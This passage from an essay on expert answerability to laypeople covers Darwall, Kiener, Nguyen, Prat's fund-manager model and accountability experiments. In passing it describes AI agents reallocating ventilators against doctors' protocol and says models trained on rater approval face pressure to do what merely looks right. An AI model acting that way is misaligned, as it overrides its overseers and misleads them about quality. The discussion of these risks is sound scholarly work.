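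Darwall uses an example to separate this authority from knowledge. A financial expert knows how you should save for retirement, and you would be foolish to ignore her, but her knowledge doesn't entitle her to give you orders. It doesn't strictly follow that you keep your own authority when you are ignorant. But if your authority comes from being a person, it is hard to see how failing to understand bile ducts could remove it.

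Darwall also explains, in *Bipolar Obligation*, why the salesman's demand differs from everyone else's. He says that anyone, as a representative person, may demand that others meet their moral obligations. When someone owes a thing *to* another person, that person has an individual authority to hold them to it, and may choose whether to use it. So a passer-by can object to careless surgery, but the salesman can also press his own claim or let it drop.

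T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) considers people far less able to judge than the salesman. Scanlon thinks that acting rightly means acting on principles nobody could reasonably reject, so that we can justify what we do to each person it affects. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't assess any justification, but Scanlon holds that we still owe them justifiable conduct. He says we should ask what they could reasonably reject if they were able to understand the question, so that in effect a trustee objects on their behalf. If we can owe justifiable conduct to someone who will never understand a justification, we can surely owe it to someone who has never studied anatomy.

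However, imagining a trustee can show that the surgeon must act in a way someone could defend to the salesman without showing that she must explain her actions to him. The salesman is also an adult who can speak for himself, so anyone who judges on his behalf should probably be someone he has chosen or can at least remove.

Hubbs has a better argument for the conversation itself. Shoemaker, whom Smith was arguing against, thinks it is pointless to demand a justification from someone who has none to give, such as a mother who thinks her serial-killer son is worthless but can't stop caring about him. Hubbs replies that we sometimes ask "Why?" to learn a person's reasons and sometimes to get them to defend what they did or else disavow it. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" has no justification, but he is still answerable, because he accepts that the question is fair and must give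 up any claim that the theft was legitimate if he can't defend it.

Hubbs is writing about people who have nothing to say, but the point also applies to the salesman, who can't assess what he hears. If the surgeon says, "I had no good reason, I was tired and wanted to go home," the salesman can understand that. If she defends herself instead, she commits herself to a claim about the duct that he can repeat to another surgeon.

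### Is the demand empty?

A critic can apply Shoemaker's reasoning about demands to answers. Shoemaker says that a demand is a form of communication, so it makes sense only if the person who receives it can respond. An answer is also a form of communication. If the salesman can only nod at it, his right to an answer looks like a right to receive letters in a language he can't read. The answer might even do harm by reassuring him, much as Guerrero thinks hearings make bad policies look respectable.

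One reply is that he can take the letter to a translator. The right is worth having as long as he can reach someone who can read the answer, and thousands of people can read a surgeon's. The reply gets weaker as the number of possible readers shrinks. If an AI system gave reasons that no human could follow, nobody could translate them for the salesman, and his right to them would be worth very little to him.

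A right can exist even if it is worth little. A person who has never read a party's programme keeps the right to vote, however badly they use it. But the critic is right that a patient's entitlement to an answer is no evidence that anybody is checking the surgeon. Anyone who defends the entitlement by saying it keeps surgeons careful has to show that it does.

### When the experts disagree

The surgeon knows more than her patient, but officials often claim to know more than citizens on questions where nobody knows very much. Peter thinks this changes what officials owe. She discusses a dispute between Darwall and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if its instructions help people do what they already had reason to do. Peter takes this to mean that the authority must have expertise or defer to it, and that luck is not enough. A flight attendant who panics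 and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone off a burning plane had no real authority. Darwall rejects expertise as the basis of legitimate authority, which he thinks must come from people's accountability to one another.

Peter thinks each of them is right about some cases. Expertise can support authority when an instruction activates a reason people already have, as when an official settles which side of the road everyone should drive on. But she thinks expertise soon becomes insufficient in politics, on issues such as abortion, climate change and social services, where both the facts and the values are hard to establish. When critics validly contest the experts' claims, legitimacy has to come from mutual accountability instead. Two people in a quarrel can agree on an arbitrator and abide by the result without knowing which of them is right.

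A court might question a scientific agency about a pesticide. If toxicologists agree on the dose that harms people, a judge who overrules them because their explanation didn't persuade her is making a mistake, and Peter says that disregarding available expertise is itself a source of illegitimacy. But the agency has no special knowledge of how much risk people should accept for cheaper food. The competence gap on that question is small, so the agency owes the public reasons that ordinary people can weigh.

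The weak point in Peter's division is the word "validly". A manufacturer can pay people to raise doubts about a settled question, and the judge may not be able to tell these from real disagreement. The evaluator therefore still needs some competence, enough to recognise when a question is open but not necessarily enough to answer it.

### Who answers for an AI system?

In the operation described earlier, an AI system watching the camera feed advised the surgeon to stop. The salesman could type "Why?" into the system and might get a fluent reply. But on Darwall's view, a demand must be addressed to someone who can respond to it as a reason and hold themselves to it, and it is at best unclear whether the system can. The surgeon only followed advice, so it can seem that nobody owes the salesman an answer. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

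Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real problem is an abundance of responsible people. He proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this *strict* moral answerability because it doesn't require fault. His main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who took every precaution but ran over a child through bad luck. The child's parents may still ask him to explain what happened and how he tried to prevent it.

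Kiener starts from the idea that a reason persists when we fail to do what it favoured. If you can't take your children to the beach today, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting the child, and now has reason to do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show the parents disrespect. He avoids that by answering them.

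Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case but doesn't claim to have proved it. Shoemaker says the driver isn't answerable, because the death doesn't reflect his judgement. One could also agree that the driver owes the parents a visit and an expression of sorrow without calling these an answer. Still, the proposal fits the salesman's situation well. The driver's answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", and it mostly gives the parents acknowledgement and assurance, which they need no training to receive.

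With AI, many people meet the two conditions at once. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol designed a self-driving car's software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the car's owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and it would not have crashed without what each of them did. Kiener holds that both must answer, and that neither owes less of an answer because the other owes one too. In the salesman's case, the surgeon, the developers and the hospital that bought the system might all have contributed to the bile leak and had a duty to guard against such harms.

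Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, work out what the person in charge should have to say. They imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. So they argue that she must write an agenda in advance that states the agent's purposes, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. Then she must inspect what it did and revise the agenda.

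Suppose the agent keeps declining one student's supervision requests. The student may ask the head why, and Baum and colleagues say the student keeps this right even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. The head has to defend her agenda. Perhaps it was reasonable to put urgent deadlines first. Perhaps she should have separated supervision requests from routine mail but couldn't have been expected to foresee the problem, which excuses her. If the agenda was sound and the system failed to follow it, the provider must answer. If nobody could properly inspect the system at all, she should not have deployed it.

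They admit that agendas and inspection records can end up being just for show. But the student is in a much better position than the salesman was with the story about the duct, because the student can judge the answer to "Did you tell it that supervision matters more than routine meetings?"

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, seem to deny that there will always be someone to ask. They give the example of AI agents that reallocate a hospital's ventilators against the doctors' protocol, after which a patient dies. The doctors didn't make the decision, and the developers couldn't have foreseen it. They then set four requirements for assigning responsibility to individuals:

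- a person bears responsibility only if they contributed causally;
- nobody bears more responsibility than they could foresee;
- at least one person or system bears a non-trivial share;
- the shares add up to the whole.

They prove that no assignment can meet all four when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop and the agents' autonomy exceeds a certain threshold. In a simplified case where three participants could each foresee only a fifth of what happened, their shares can add up to at most 60%, so 40% belongs to nobody. More oversight or transparency doesn't help while the agents remain that autonomous.

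The theorem is a serious problem for dividing up liability, but Kiener can accept it and still conclude that the doctors and the developers all owe the patient's family an answer. He doesn't limit answerability to what people could foresee, or treat it as a fixed amount that people share out. The theorem does suggest that the answers may be disappointing. Six people could each truthfully tell the family that they took proper care and that the outcome was beyond their control.

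### "Why did you rely on it?"

The surgeon doesn't know why the system's output was "stop", so she can't tell the salesman. She can tell him why she followed it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes what would make that a good answer. Delegating a decision can be responsible if people understand the grounds for delegating it, how far the delegation goes and when they should reconsider. Saying "the computer told me to" is a crude form of what the same work discusses as "agency laundering", which is using technology to obscure who is responsible and to block demands for an account.

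A good result doesn't show that she had good grounds. Researchers often test whether people accept correct advice from AI and reject incorrect advice, but *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) objects that these tests don't show what that reliance is based on. A surgeon who follows the screen's advice every time will be right whenever the screen is, like the flight attendant with the lucky instructions.

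"It has always worked for me" is not much of an answer either. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. Each satisfactory use makes people more trusting, while severe failures may be too rare to correct them. The paper also proposes that operators record their justification for important decisions in their own words. If the surgeon had done this before she stopped, the salesman could compare the record with what she tells him now, and she would find it harder to invent a rationalisation.

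Can he judge the rest of her answer? It depends on which part.

| What he might ask | Whether he can judge the answer |
|---|---|
| Do you know how often it is wrong in cases like mine? | Yes, since she either has a figure or hasn't |
| Is that figure reliable? | Hardly, without someone who can assess the tests |
| Did you look for the duct yourself? | Partly, by checking her answer against the recording or the nurse's account |
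| Did anyone who chose the system profit from it? | Yes, if he can get the facts |

Suppose the surgeon tells him that the system is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that one patient in ten has a badly inflamed gallbladder, as he did, and that the system is right for only 70% of those patients and about 98% of the others. Her figure is true but badly misleading for him. He sells insurance, so he knows that the accident rate for all drivers is a poor guide to the risk of a nineteen-year-old in a sports car. He may well ask how often the system is right in inflamed cases, even though he couldn't identify a bile duct on a diagram.

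He could also ask when she last overruled the system. The surgeons who accepted three-fifths of an AI's wrong suggestions about where to cut would presumably have found this hard to answer. A surgeon who has never overruled the system isn't necessarily careless, because the system may be excellent, but she can't claim that her judgement was much of a safeguard.

So the competence gap is usually narrower when he judges her reliance on the system than when he judges the system's reasons, and part of the remaining gap is in statistics, which more people can help him with. But her answer only defends a policy of trusting the system in cases like his, and that policy may be sound even if the advice was wrong for him. It doesn't tell him why he has a drain in his side, which is what he wanted to know. If nobody has tested the system on inflamed gallbladders, though, she has no good defence even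 of the policy, and he can recognise that without knowing any surgery.

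## How does answering to people who cannot follow the reasons change what experts do?

An experienced surgeon knows while she is operating that somebody will probably ask the salesman's question afterward, and she knows roughly how much of an answer he will be able to follow. She can do what she thinks best and prepare a different reason for him, or she can choose whatever will be easiest to explain.

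### Inventing a reason

By 2002 British governments had spent two decades imposing audits, targets and league tables on schools, hospitals and the police. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures of that year, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that these measures often got in the way of their real work. Elsewhere in the lectures she said that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Head teachers, for example, may write bland and uninformative references.

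Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* gives the example of a doctor who decides how to treat a patient by trained instinct. The doctor has to report which official diagnostic criteria the patient met, because an outsider can check criteria but not an instinct. So the doctor records something that fits the criteria and treats the patient as planned.

If a doctor treats a patient on a good instinct and then records a post hoc rationalisation, the patient loses nothing. But the file misleads even a competent reader, because it doesn't give the reason that guided the treatment and a careless doctor's file would look the same. Once people know that doctors fill in forms this way, they have less reason to believe any of the forms, which is why O'Neill thinks transparency can undermine trust.

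She also notes that reports of mistrust increased in the same years as audits did. This is weak evidence by her own standards, since she argues that people who tell pollsters they don't trust hospital consultants still want operations. Her case rests on the mechanism and on what professionals said about their work.

### Changing the decision

Nguyen reads O'Neill as saying that transparency changes what experts write but not what they do. This reading fits O'Neill's remark about massaging the truth, but her lectures also describe changes in conduct. If an exam board sets easier papers in a subject, she says, schools have a reason to choose that board's syllabus even if it is educationally worse. Hospitals can shorten their waiting lists by concentrating on the procedures that reduce them fastest.

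Nguyen's own argument, which he calls epistemic intrusion, explains how scrutiny can reach the decision itself:

1. Transparency to the public requires experts to justify what they do to non-experts.
2. Non-experts have no access to many of the reasons on which experts act.
3. So experts come under pressure to offer justifications in terms that non-experts can use.
4. That pressure distorts, more or less severely, what experts say and do.

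The argument depends mostly on the claim about access. Sometimes an expert can write out all her reasoning, but assessing it still takes training, as with a statistician's verdict on someone else's analysis. In other cases she can't write it out. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is ill, from some combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact. Nguyen says that if paediatricians could act only on reasons they could spell out, they would have to reason like beginners, who need explicit rules because they have no trained eye.

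How far the pressure reaches depends partly on what overseers can check for themselves. Nguyen distinguishes three effects, which the surgeon could show as follows:

- **Deception.** She stops because the tissue feels wrong and tells the patient that she had lost sight of the duct. This works only while nobody can check her story.
- **Limitation.** The hospital now records every operation. She stops only when the recording will show something that a patient would accept as a reason, but within that limit she still uses her own judgement.
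- **Guidance.** She starts to choose operations *because* they will sound right to patients. She may do this for a reward, in which case she can still weigh the reward against her other aims, or she may come to believe that sounding right is what good surgery is.

Nguyen's main example of guidance is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence its key measure was overhead, the share of donations that a charity spends on staff and administration. Donors want their money to reach the people it is meant for, but most can't judge whether a charity's work is effective. Overhead is easy to compare and seems sensible to minimise, so donors followed the ratings and charities competed for donations by cutting it. Past a certain point, the cuts left charities with too few workers, and sometimes without the right specialists, to do their work well. No one had to lie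 for this to happen. Nguyen admits that he used the ratings for years, and says they looked good to him only because he knew almost nothing about charities.

He also discusses the National Endowment for the Arts, a US funding agency. Its critics in Congress suspected it of favouring friends and pointed to poor box-office returns for the plays it had supported. The agency could have replied that a play was daring or groundbreaking, but a member of Congress without a trained eye can't tell sincere praise of that kind from nepotism. The argument therefore moved to ticket sales, which anybody can count.

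Guidance can also grow stronger over time. Nguyen cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools, whose administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other loyalties. Within a decade, most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple published numbers, which Nguyen chose because they show the harm most clearly. It applies less to a patient's question or a court hearing, where the expert has some time to explain and the evaluator can ask what she means. The surgeon who lost sight of the duct could outline her reason in five minutes. The one who stopped because the tissue felt wrong would have more trouble explaining why, though she may well be the better surgeon.

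### Which audience, and how often

The pressure is weaker when the audience consists of other experts. Nguyen, who ran his philosophy department's assessments for years, describes a form of expert-aimed transparency in which a department might send samples of its students' writing to a philosopher at another university, who can recognise a clear argument. This would reassure someone who trusts philosophers in general, but not a state legislator who suspects the whole subject is worthless. Public-aimed transparency has to satisfy the legislator too, so universities have begun to report graduation rates and graduates' salaries. These are easy to check, but they don't measure most of what Nguyen thinks he teaches, such as curiosity and intellectual humility.

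Nguyen concludes that people must trade trust against transparency, because bias and expertise both operate through judgements that nobody has to explain. Philosophy departments used to hire on an intuitive sense of who was good at philosophy, which perpetuated the dominance of white men. Simple counts exposed this, but a department that hired on publication counts alone would lose its trained judgement of quality. Nguyen suggests that any leash on experts should be "a long and loose one". He would scrutinise them most closely where the stakes are high and corruption is likely, and would prefer occasional inspections to constant ones.

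He allows that explaining oneself to outsiders does much less harm where the experts' knowledge is incomplete. One of his examples is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Data about a person's social and economic position makes the predictions more accurate, but using it seems to violate equality before the law. The developers making this choice are experts in machine learning, not fairness, so having to defend it in ordinary language doesn't force them to abandon any expertise. Doctors' knowledge is incomplete in a similar way, since each patient knows best what matters to them. The surgeon may have no way to convey how the tissue felt, but she and the salesman can discuss on equal terms whether a smaller risk of a severed duct was worth two weeks with a drain.

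### Doing what looks right

Economists have studied a related problem, in which officials or advisers want other people to think well of them. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* compares officials who must face re-election ("politicians") with officials who need not ("judges"). Elections let the public remove bad officials and discipline the rest. They can also lead officials to give too little weight to minorities and to pander, doing what voters believe is best even when the officials know better. In the model, judges are the better choice when the public knows little about a decision and would be slow to find out whether it was a good one, so many technical decisions are poorly suited to popular control.

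An official's spending can depend on what voters can see. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, an official spends public money on particular groups to signal that she shares their concerns. If voters can't see the effect on the public deficit, she runs a larger deficit than an official who doesn't answer to them. If they can see it but don't know how inclined she is to spend, she may spend less to look prudent.

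These voters are badly informed, but *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that scrutiny can do harm even when the people watching reason perfectly. Prat's example uses abstract signals, but the same numbers could also describe fund managers.

Suppose 80 managers each choose between shares in a technology company and shares in a brewery. Half of the managers are able, but neither they nor their clients know which half. Technology does better in half of the cases. An able manager's analysis is always right when technology will do better, but no more reliable than a coin toss when the brewery will. The other managers' analysis is right half the time, whichever company will do better. The managers care only about whether their clients think them able.

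In the first case, clients learn only whether their manager picked the winner. If all the managers follow their own analysis, 50 of the 80 pick it, and 30 of those 50 are able. A client whose manager succeeded should think it 60% likely that the manager is able. Only 10 of the 30 who failed are able, so their clients should put the chance at 33%. (Prat gives 40%, which seems to be a slip because it doesn't follow from his assumptions.) Every manager therefore wants to succeed, and the best way to do so is to follow their own analysis.

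Now let the clients also see which shares the manager bought. If all the managers went on following their analysis, they would divide like this:

| Shares bought | Technology did better | The brewery did better |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 20 able, 10 not | 10 able, 10 not |
| Brewery | 0 able, 10 not | 10 able, 10 not |

Clients see a two-thirds chance that a manager who bought technology shares is able if those shares did better, and a one-half chance if they didn't. They see at most a one-half chance that a manager who bought brewery shares is able, and no chance if technology did better. So buying technology shares never looks worse and sometimes looks better, and a manager whose analysis favours the brewery will buy them anyway. In the end, every manager ignores the analysis and buys the same shares. Only 40 of them pick the winner, instead of 50, and because they all made the same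 choice, the clients learn nothing about who is able.

This is consistent with Holmstrom's proof that any informative signal is worth having, because Holmstrom's principal can write a contract that adjusts the agent's pay to the signal, while Prat's clients can only form an opinion and then keep the manager or find another. Once the manager has bought the shares, a client always gains by looking at them. The harm arises because the manager knows beforehand that the client will look. A client might therefore do well to promise never to look, but would then be tempted to break the promise.

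Letting clients see the choice isn't always harmful. If able managers were also right at least three quarters of the time when the brewery was going to do better, buying its shares would no longer look so bad. Managers could then follow their analysis in full view, and clients would learn more about them than from results alone. Prat writes that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," so it is safer for clients to see a choice when they are more likely to find out how it turned out. He thinks this may be why governments with freedom-of-information laws still protect unfinished deliberations. Sweden, for example, releases the working papers behind a decision only after implementing it.

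Prat has suggestive evidence about real managers. A 1992 study of American funds found that pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though professionals monitor pension funds closely and small investors mostly look at a mutual fund's yearly return. One explanation considered in the study was that pension fund managers have to explain their strategies to clients. The comparison can't show that this was the cause, since the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

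In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014), Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita use a series of models to show that making voters better informed or more rational can make politicians' behaviour better or worse, because politicians respond to what voters know. This complicates Guerrero's complaint about ignorant voters, since curing one kind of ignorance while leaving another in place could make things worse. For example, Prat's clients who see the shares know strictly more than those who don't, but their managers serve them less well.

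AI models that companies train on human raters' approval face a similar pressure to do whatever looks right to the rater.

### What people do when they expect to explain themselves

Psychologists have tested the effect of expecting to be questioned by telling some people in an experiment that they will have to justify their judgements. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research, with a list of 190 references. They found that it makes people think harder and more self-critically only in rather special circumstances. People need to know about it before they have formed an opinion, because afterwards they tend to look for ways to defend what they already think. And the audience should be one

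- whose views they don't know;
- that is interested in accuracy;
- that is interested in how they reached their judgement, more than in which judgement they reached;
- that is reasonably well informed;
- that has a legitimate reason for asking.

Not knowing the audience's views matters because people who know or can guess them tend to shift towards them, which takes much less effort than thinking. If they have no idea what the audience wants to hear, they have to prepare for objections from any direction, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". The requirement that the audience be well informed seems to be the one that excludes the salesman.

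*Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995) used a fairly realistic task. In two sessions over a fortnight, 247 undergraduates worked through an office exercise, watched a videotaped simulation, and then rated how well people had performed. Those who had to justify their ratings gave more accurate ones. This is good evidence that expecting to justify a judgement can improve it, but the participants were students rating performances on a screen, not experts answering to people who know less than they do.

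Results with working professionals have been less encouraging. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about an advertisement, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part. Being accountable did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. The staff could be expected to know these people's preferences, unlike those of strangers in a laboratory.

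Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, come closest to testing whether the audience's expertise matters. Students at the University of North Carolina wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded their own essays. Some first learned that they would have to explain and defend their grades to someone called Chris Becker. One experiment described Chris to half of its 82 students as a star doctoral student in logic and English composition, and to the other half as a high school senior who was active in sports and hoped to go to college.

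On a scale with 11 grades, the students who expected to defend themselves gave their essays an average of 7.71, a little below a B. The others averaged 9.43, somewhat above a B plus. Students also graded themselves lower when Chris was the doctoral student, but the effect of having to defend the grades did not differ detectably between the two versions of Chris. So people may restrain themselves even for an audience they don't think much of. (They rated the pupil's standing as an essay reviewer at 2.8 out of 7, and the doctoral student's at 6.5.)

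Each combination of conditions had only about 20 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two audiences. Nobody graded the essays independently, so we don't know whether the lower self-grades were more accurate. They would be if the students had been overrating their work, as earlier research suggests people generally do. The competence gap was also much narrower than the one between the salesman and his surgeon, because a pupil can read an essay about Mars and see whether it makes sense.

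A further experiment, with 150 students, separated the effect of explaining from the effect of being identified. Some students had to justify their grades in writing without giving their names, knowing that Chris would scrutinise what they wrote. Their average was 7.94, not significantly different from the 8.27 of students who didn't have to justify anything. Only those who had to defend their grades under their own names had a clearly lower average, 7.21. In a fourth experiment, Sedikides and colleagues traced the effect to the expectation of being evaluated, which made students think about their weaknesses.

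Later reviews mostly agree with Lerner and Tetlock that the effects of accountability depend on the circumstances. Lerner (2003) offers a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Hall (2015) denies that it is "universally positive" and lists studies that link it to wasted resources, more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that support a preference for audiences interested in how people reached a judgement, but also points out blind spots in them.

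### Can the question help before anyone judges the answer?

Experiments show that having to answer to someone can improve people's work even before any verdict. Students in Mero and Motowidlo's experiment made more accurate ratings when they expected to have to defend them. But the experiments and the economic models both suggest that this improvement is less likely when people can work out in advance what will satisfy the evaluator. Charities knew that donors liked low overhead, the fund managers knew which shares would make them look able, and politicians who pander know which policy is popular. They could all satisfy their evaluators without thinking harder about the right thing to do.

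A poorly informed evaluator is often easy to predict. Experts learn which answers patients accept, and a surgeon who has given the sketch of the liver to 200 people without an awkward question probably no longer thinks of it as a test. The students in the laboratory, by contrast, expected only one conversation with Chris Becker, whom they had never met. No study described here followed experts over years of answering to people who couldn't detect their mistakes, and the effect might well fade.

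The surgeon can't predict who else will hear her answer. The salesman may accept it and never think about it again, or he may tell a sister-in-law who is a surgical nurse, or mention the inflamed duct to the next doctor who examines him. If she thinks there is a fair chance that her answer will reach someone with medical training, she has a reason to prepare one that would convince a surgeon, and the easiest way to have one ready is to have operated for good reasons.

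## Can the evaluator judge results instead of reasons?

The salesman can see that he has a drain in his side, even though he can't tell whether his surgeon had a good reason to stop. If he judged surgeons by how their patients fared, he wouldn't need to follow their reasons, and the surgeons would gain nothing by inventing better ones. People already judge restaurants and plumbers this way.

Aristotle's *Politics* considers whether an evaluator could judge magistrates by results instead of reasons. The Athenian lawgiver Solon had let ordinary citizens elect magistrates and call them to account, but not hold such offices individually. Aristotle begins with an objection. A physician is the best judge of whether someone has healed a patient, so physicians should answer to physicians, and people in general to their peers. (He would also accept the verdict of an intelligent person who has studied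 medicine.) Similarly, people who know geometry should choose a geometer. By this argument, ordinary citizens should neither elect magistrates nor call them to account.

Aristotle replies that ordinary people may judge as well as experts when they judge together, and that the maker of a thing isn't always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a ship's pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, and dinner guests judge a feast better than the cook.

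The objection started from medicine, but none of these examples is medical. If guests hate a feast, it has failed, because a feast is supposed to please them. But a patient can hate a treatment that works, which is why Plato's jury of children was wrong about the doctor.

### When the guest knows best

Users can judge by results if they experience the outcome soon enough to do something about it and can trace it to the person they are judging. A ship's pilot can judge a rudder's maker this way because he feels the ship respond at the first turn and has steered enough ships to tell a bad rudder from a strong current. A householder can judge a roofer by a leaking roof, but can't judge an electrician this way if dangerous wiring gives no trouble for twenty years and then burns the house down. Someone who will live beside a nuclear waste store in 500 years cannot judge the people who are designing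 it now.

The salesman saw his result within days, but he can't easily tell whether the surgeon was responsible for it, because bile can leak even after a good operation. Suppose that careful surgeons have a leak in 2% of such operations and careless surgeons in 6%, and that half of all surgeons are careless. After a leak, a patient should think it 75% likely that his surgeon is careless. After an operation without a leak, he should think it 49% likely, so most patients learn almost nothing about their surgeons from their results.

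A patient who rejects his surgeon's work whenever bile leaks will accept 98% of careful work and 94% of careless work, a discrimination of only 0.04. If being careful lowers a surgeon's payoff by 20, as acting well did in the earlier model, the penalty for a leak would have to exceed 500 for the surgeon to prefer being careful.

Someone who could see the results of 100 operations by each surgeon would do much better. If they rejected every surgeon with four or more leaks, they would accept about 86% of the careful surgeons and 14% of the careless ones. That is better than the expert in the earlier model, and it requires only counting. But the most skilful surgeons may take the most inflamed gallbladders and have more leaks as a result. Allowing for that requires some medical knowledge, so a narrower competence gap remains.

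### Choosing between experts

Few patients can get such figures. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks what else a layperson could go on when two experts disagree. Suppose the salesman consults another surgeon, who says that a competent colleague would have found the duct and finished the job. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that could help the salesman decide which surgeon to believe.

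The salesman could listen to the surgeons' arguments. He can't check most of what they say about anatomy, but he may notice that one surgeon answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first surgeon has greater expertise. Quick and smooth answers are weaker evidence, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

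He could also find out how many other surgeons agree with each of them. But a guru with a thousand disciples who believe whatever he believes is no more credible than a guru with none. On Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a junior colleague backs the salesman's surgeon 80% of the time, whether the surgeon is right or wrong, her support is no evidence for him. If the colleague backs the surgeon 90% of the time when the surgeon is right and 45% when the surgeon is wrong, her support doubles the odds that the surgeon is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general.

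Credentials record other experts' approval, so they raise the same problem. They show that people in the field think the holder has mastered its methods, which is weak evidence of competence if the field has little real expertise. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that this is true of much of the mental health profession.

A layperson can often discover experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. However, both experts may have something to gain, as when two surgeons compete for patients. A bias shared by a whole profession is very hard for a layperson to detect.

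Goldman thinks the best evidence of expertise may be a person's track record. Assessing one seems to require knowing which of the expert's past answers were correct, but he points out that a question can be too hard for laypeople at one time and easy for them later. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who couldn't repair an air conditioner can tell that it is working again. A person who keeps getting such questions right, when there are thousands of possible wrong answers, probably knows something the rest of us don't. Laypeople can then place some trust in the people this expert has trained or recommends.

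Laypeople can rarely obtain an expert's track record. A juror who hears two expert witnesses, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look into their past cases. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also distinguishes assessing an issue from assessing the people who testify about it, and a track record helps with assessing the people. A surgeon with an excellent record can still be careless in a particular operation.

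### When the buyer never finds out

A layperson can check a predicted eclipse by waiting for it, but some expert judgments stay hard for a layperson to check. If the surgeon had removed the patient's gallbladder when he needed only a change of diet, he would have recovered and thanked her. Economists call such services credence goods. The buyer can see how things turned out but can't judge, even afterwards, whether he needed that service. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying and judge a wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair doesn't know whether a cheap one would have been enough.

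*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes how a dishonest mechanic can use this advantage to do too little, do too much, or charge for work he hasn't done. It also mentions a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Other explanations are possible, such as differences in health, but we would expect this result if surgeons operated less readily on people who could question them.

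Dulleck and colleagues tested remedies in a laboratory with 936 students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each of 16 rounds, every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be serious or minor, but didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 to the buyer. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. Each seller posted a price for each treatment. If a buyer accepted a seller's offer, the seller learned what the problem was, chose a treatment and charged one of the posted prices. A buyer who accepted no offer received 1.6.

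The experimenters varied two rules. Under *liability*, sellers had to solve the problem. Under *verifiability*, they could charge only for the treatment they had provided. In theory, either rule should be enough to get buyers the right treatment. Liability prevents sellers from doing too little. Under verifiability, a seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one makes a profit of 4 either way and so has no reason to provide the wrong one, and buyers can work this out from the prices.

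| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers who accepted | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Serious problems given the cheap treatment | 53% | 60% | none | none |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyer's average profit per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability made a large difference and verifiability made almost none. Sellers under verifiability rarely set prices that removed the temptation to cheat. The pair of prices they chose most often was 6 and 8, which earned them 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Without liability, buyers would have made more money by not trading.

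These buyers were in some ways better placed than Aristotle's householder, because they learned at the end of each round whether the treatment had worked. Without liability, 57% of those whose problem had been solved bought again in the next round, compared with 32% of those whose seller had done too little. In some sessions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With neither rule in force, recognition raised the share who accepted from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging, but sellers still gave the cheap treatment for 56% of serious problems. Letting buyers choose among four sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but again did not improve the treatment.

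One reason is probably that cheating often went undetected. The cheap treatment solved every minor problem, so a seller who always provided it satisfied about half of the customers. With neither rule in force, more than a quarter of sellers always gave the cheap treatment, but more than a quarter always gave the right one.

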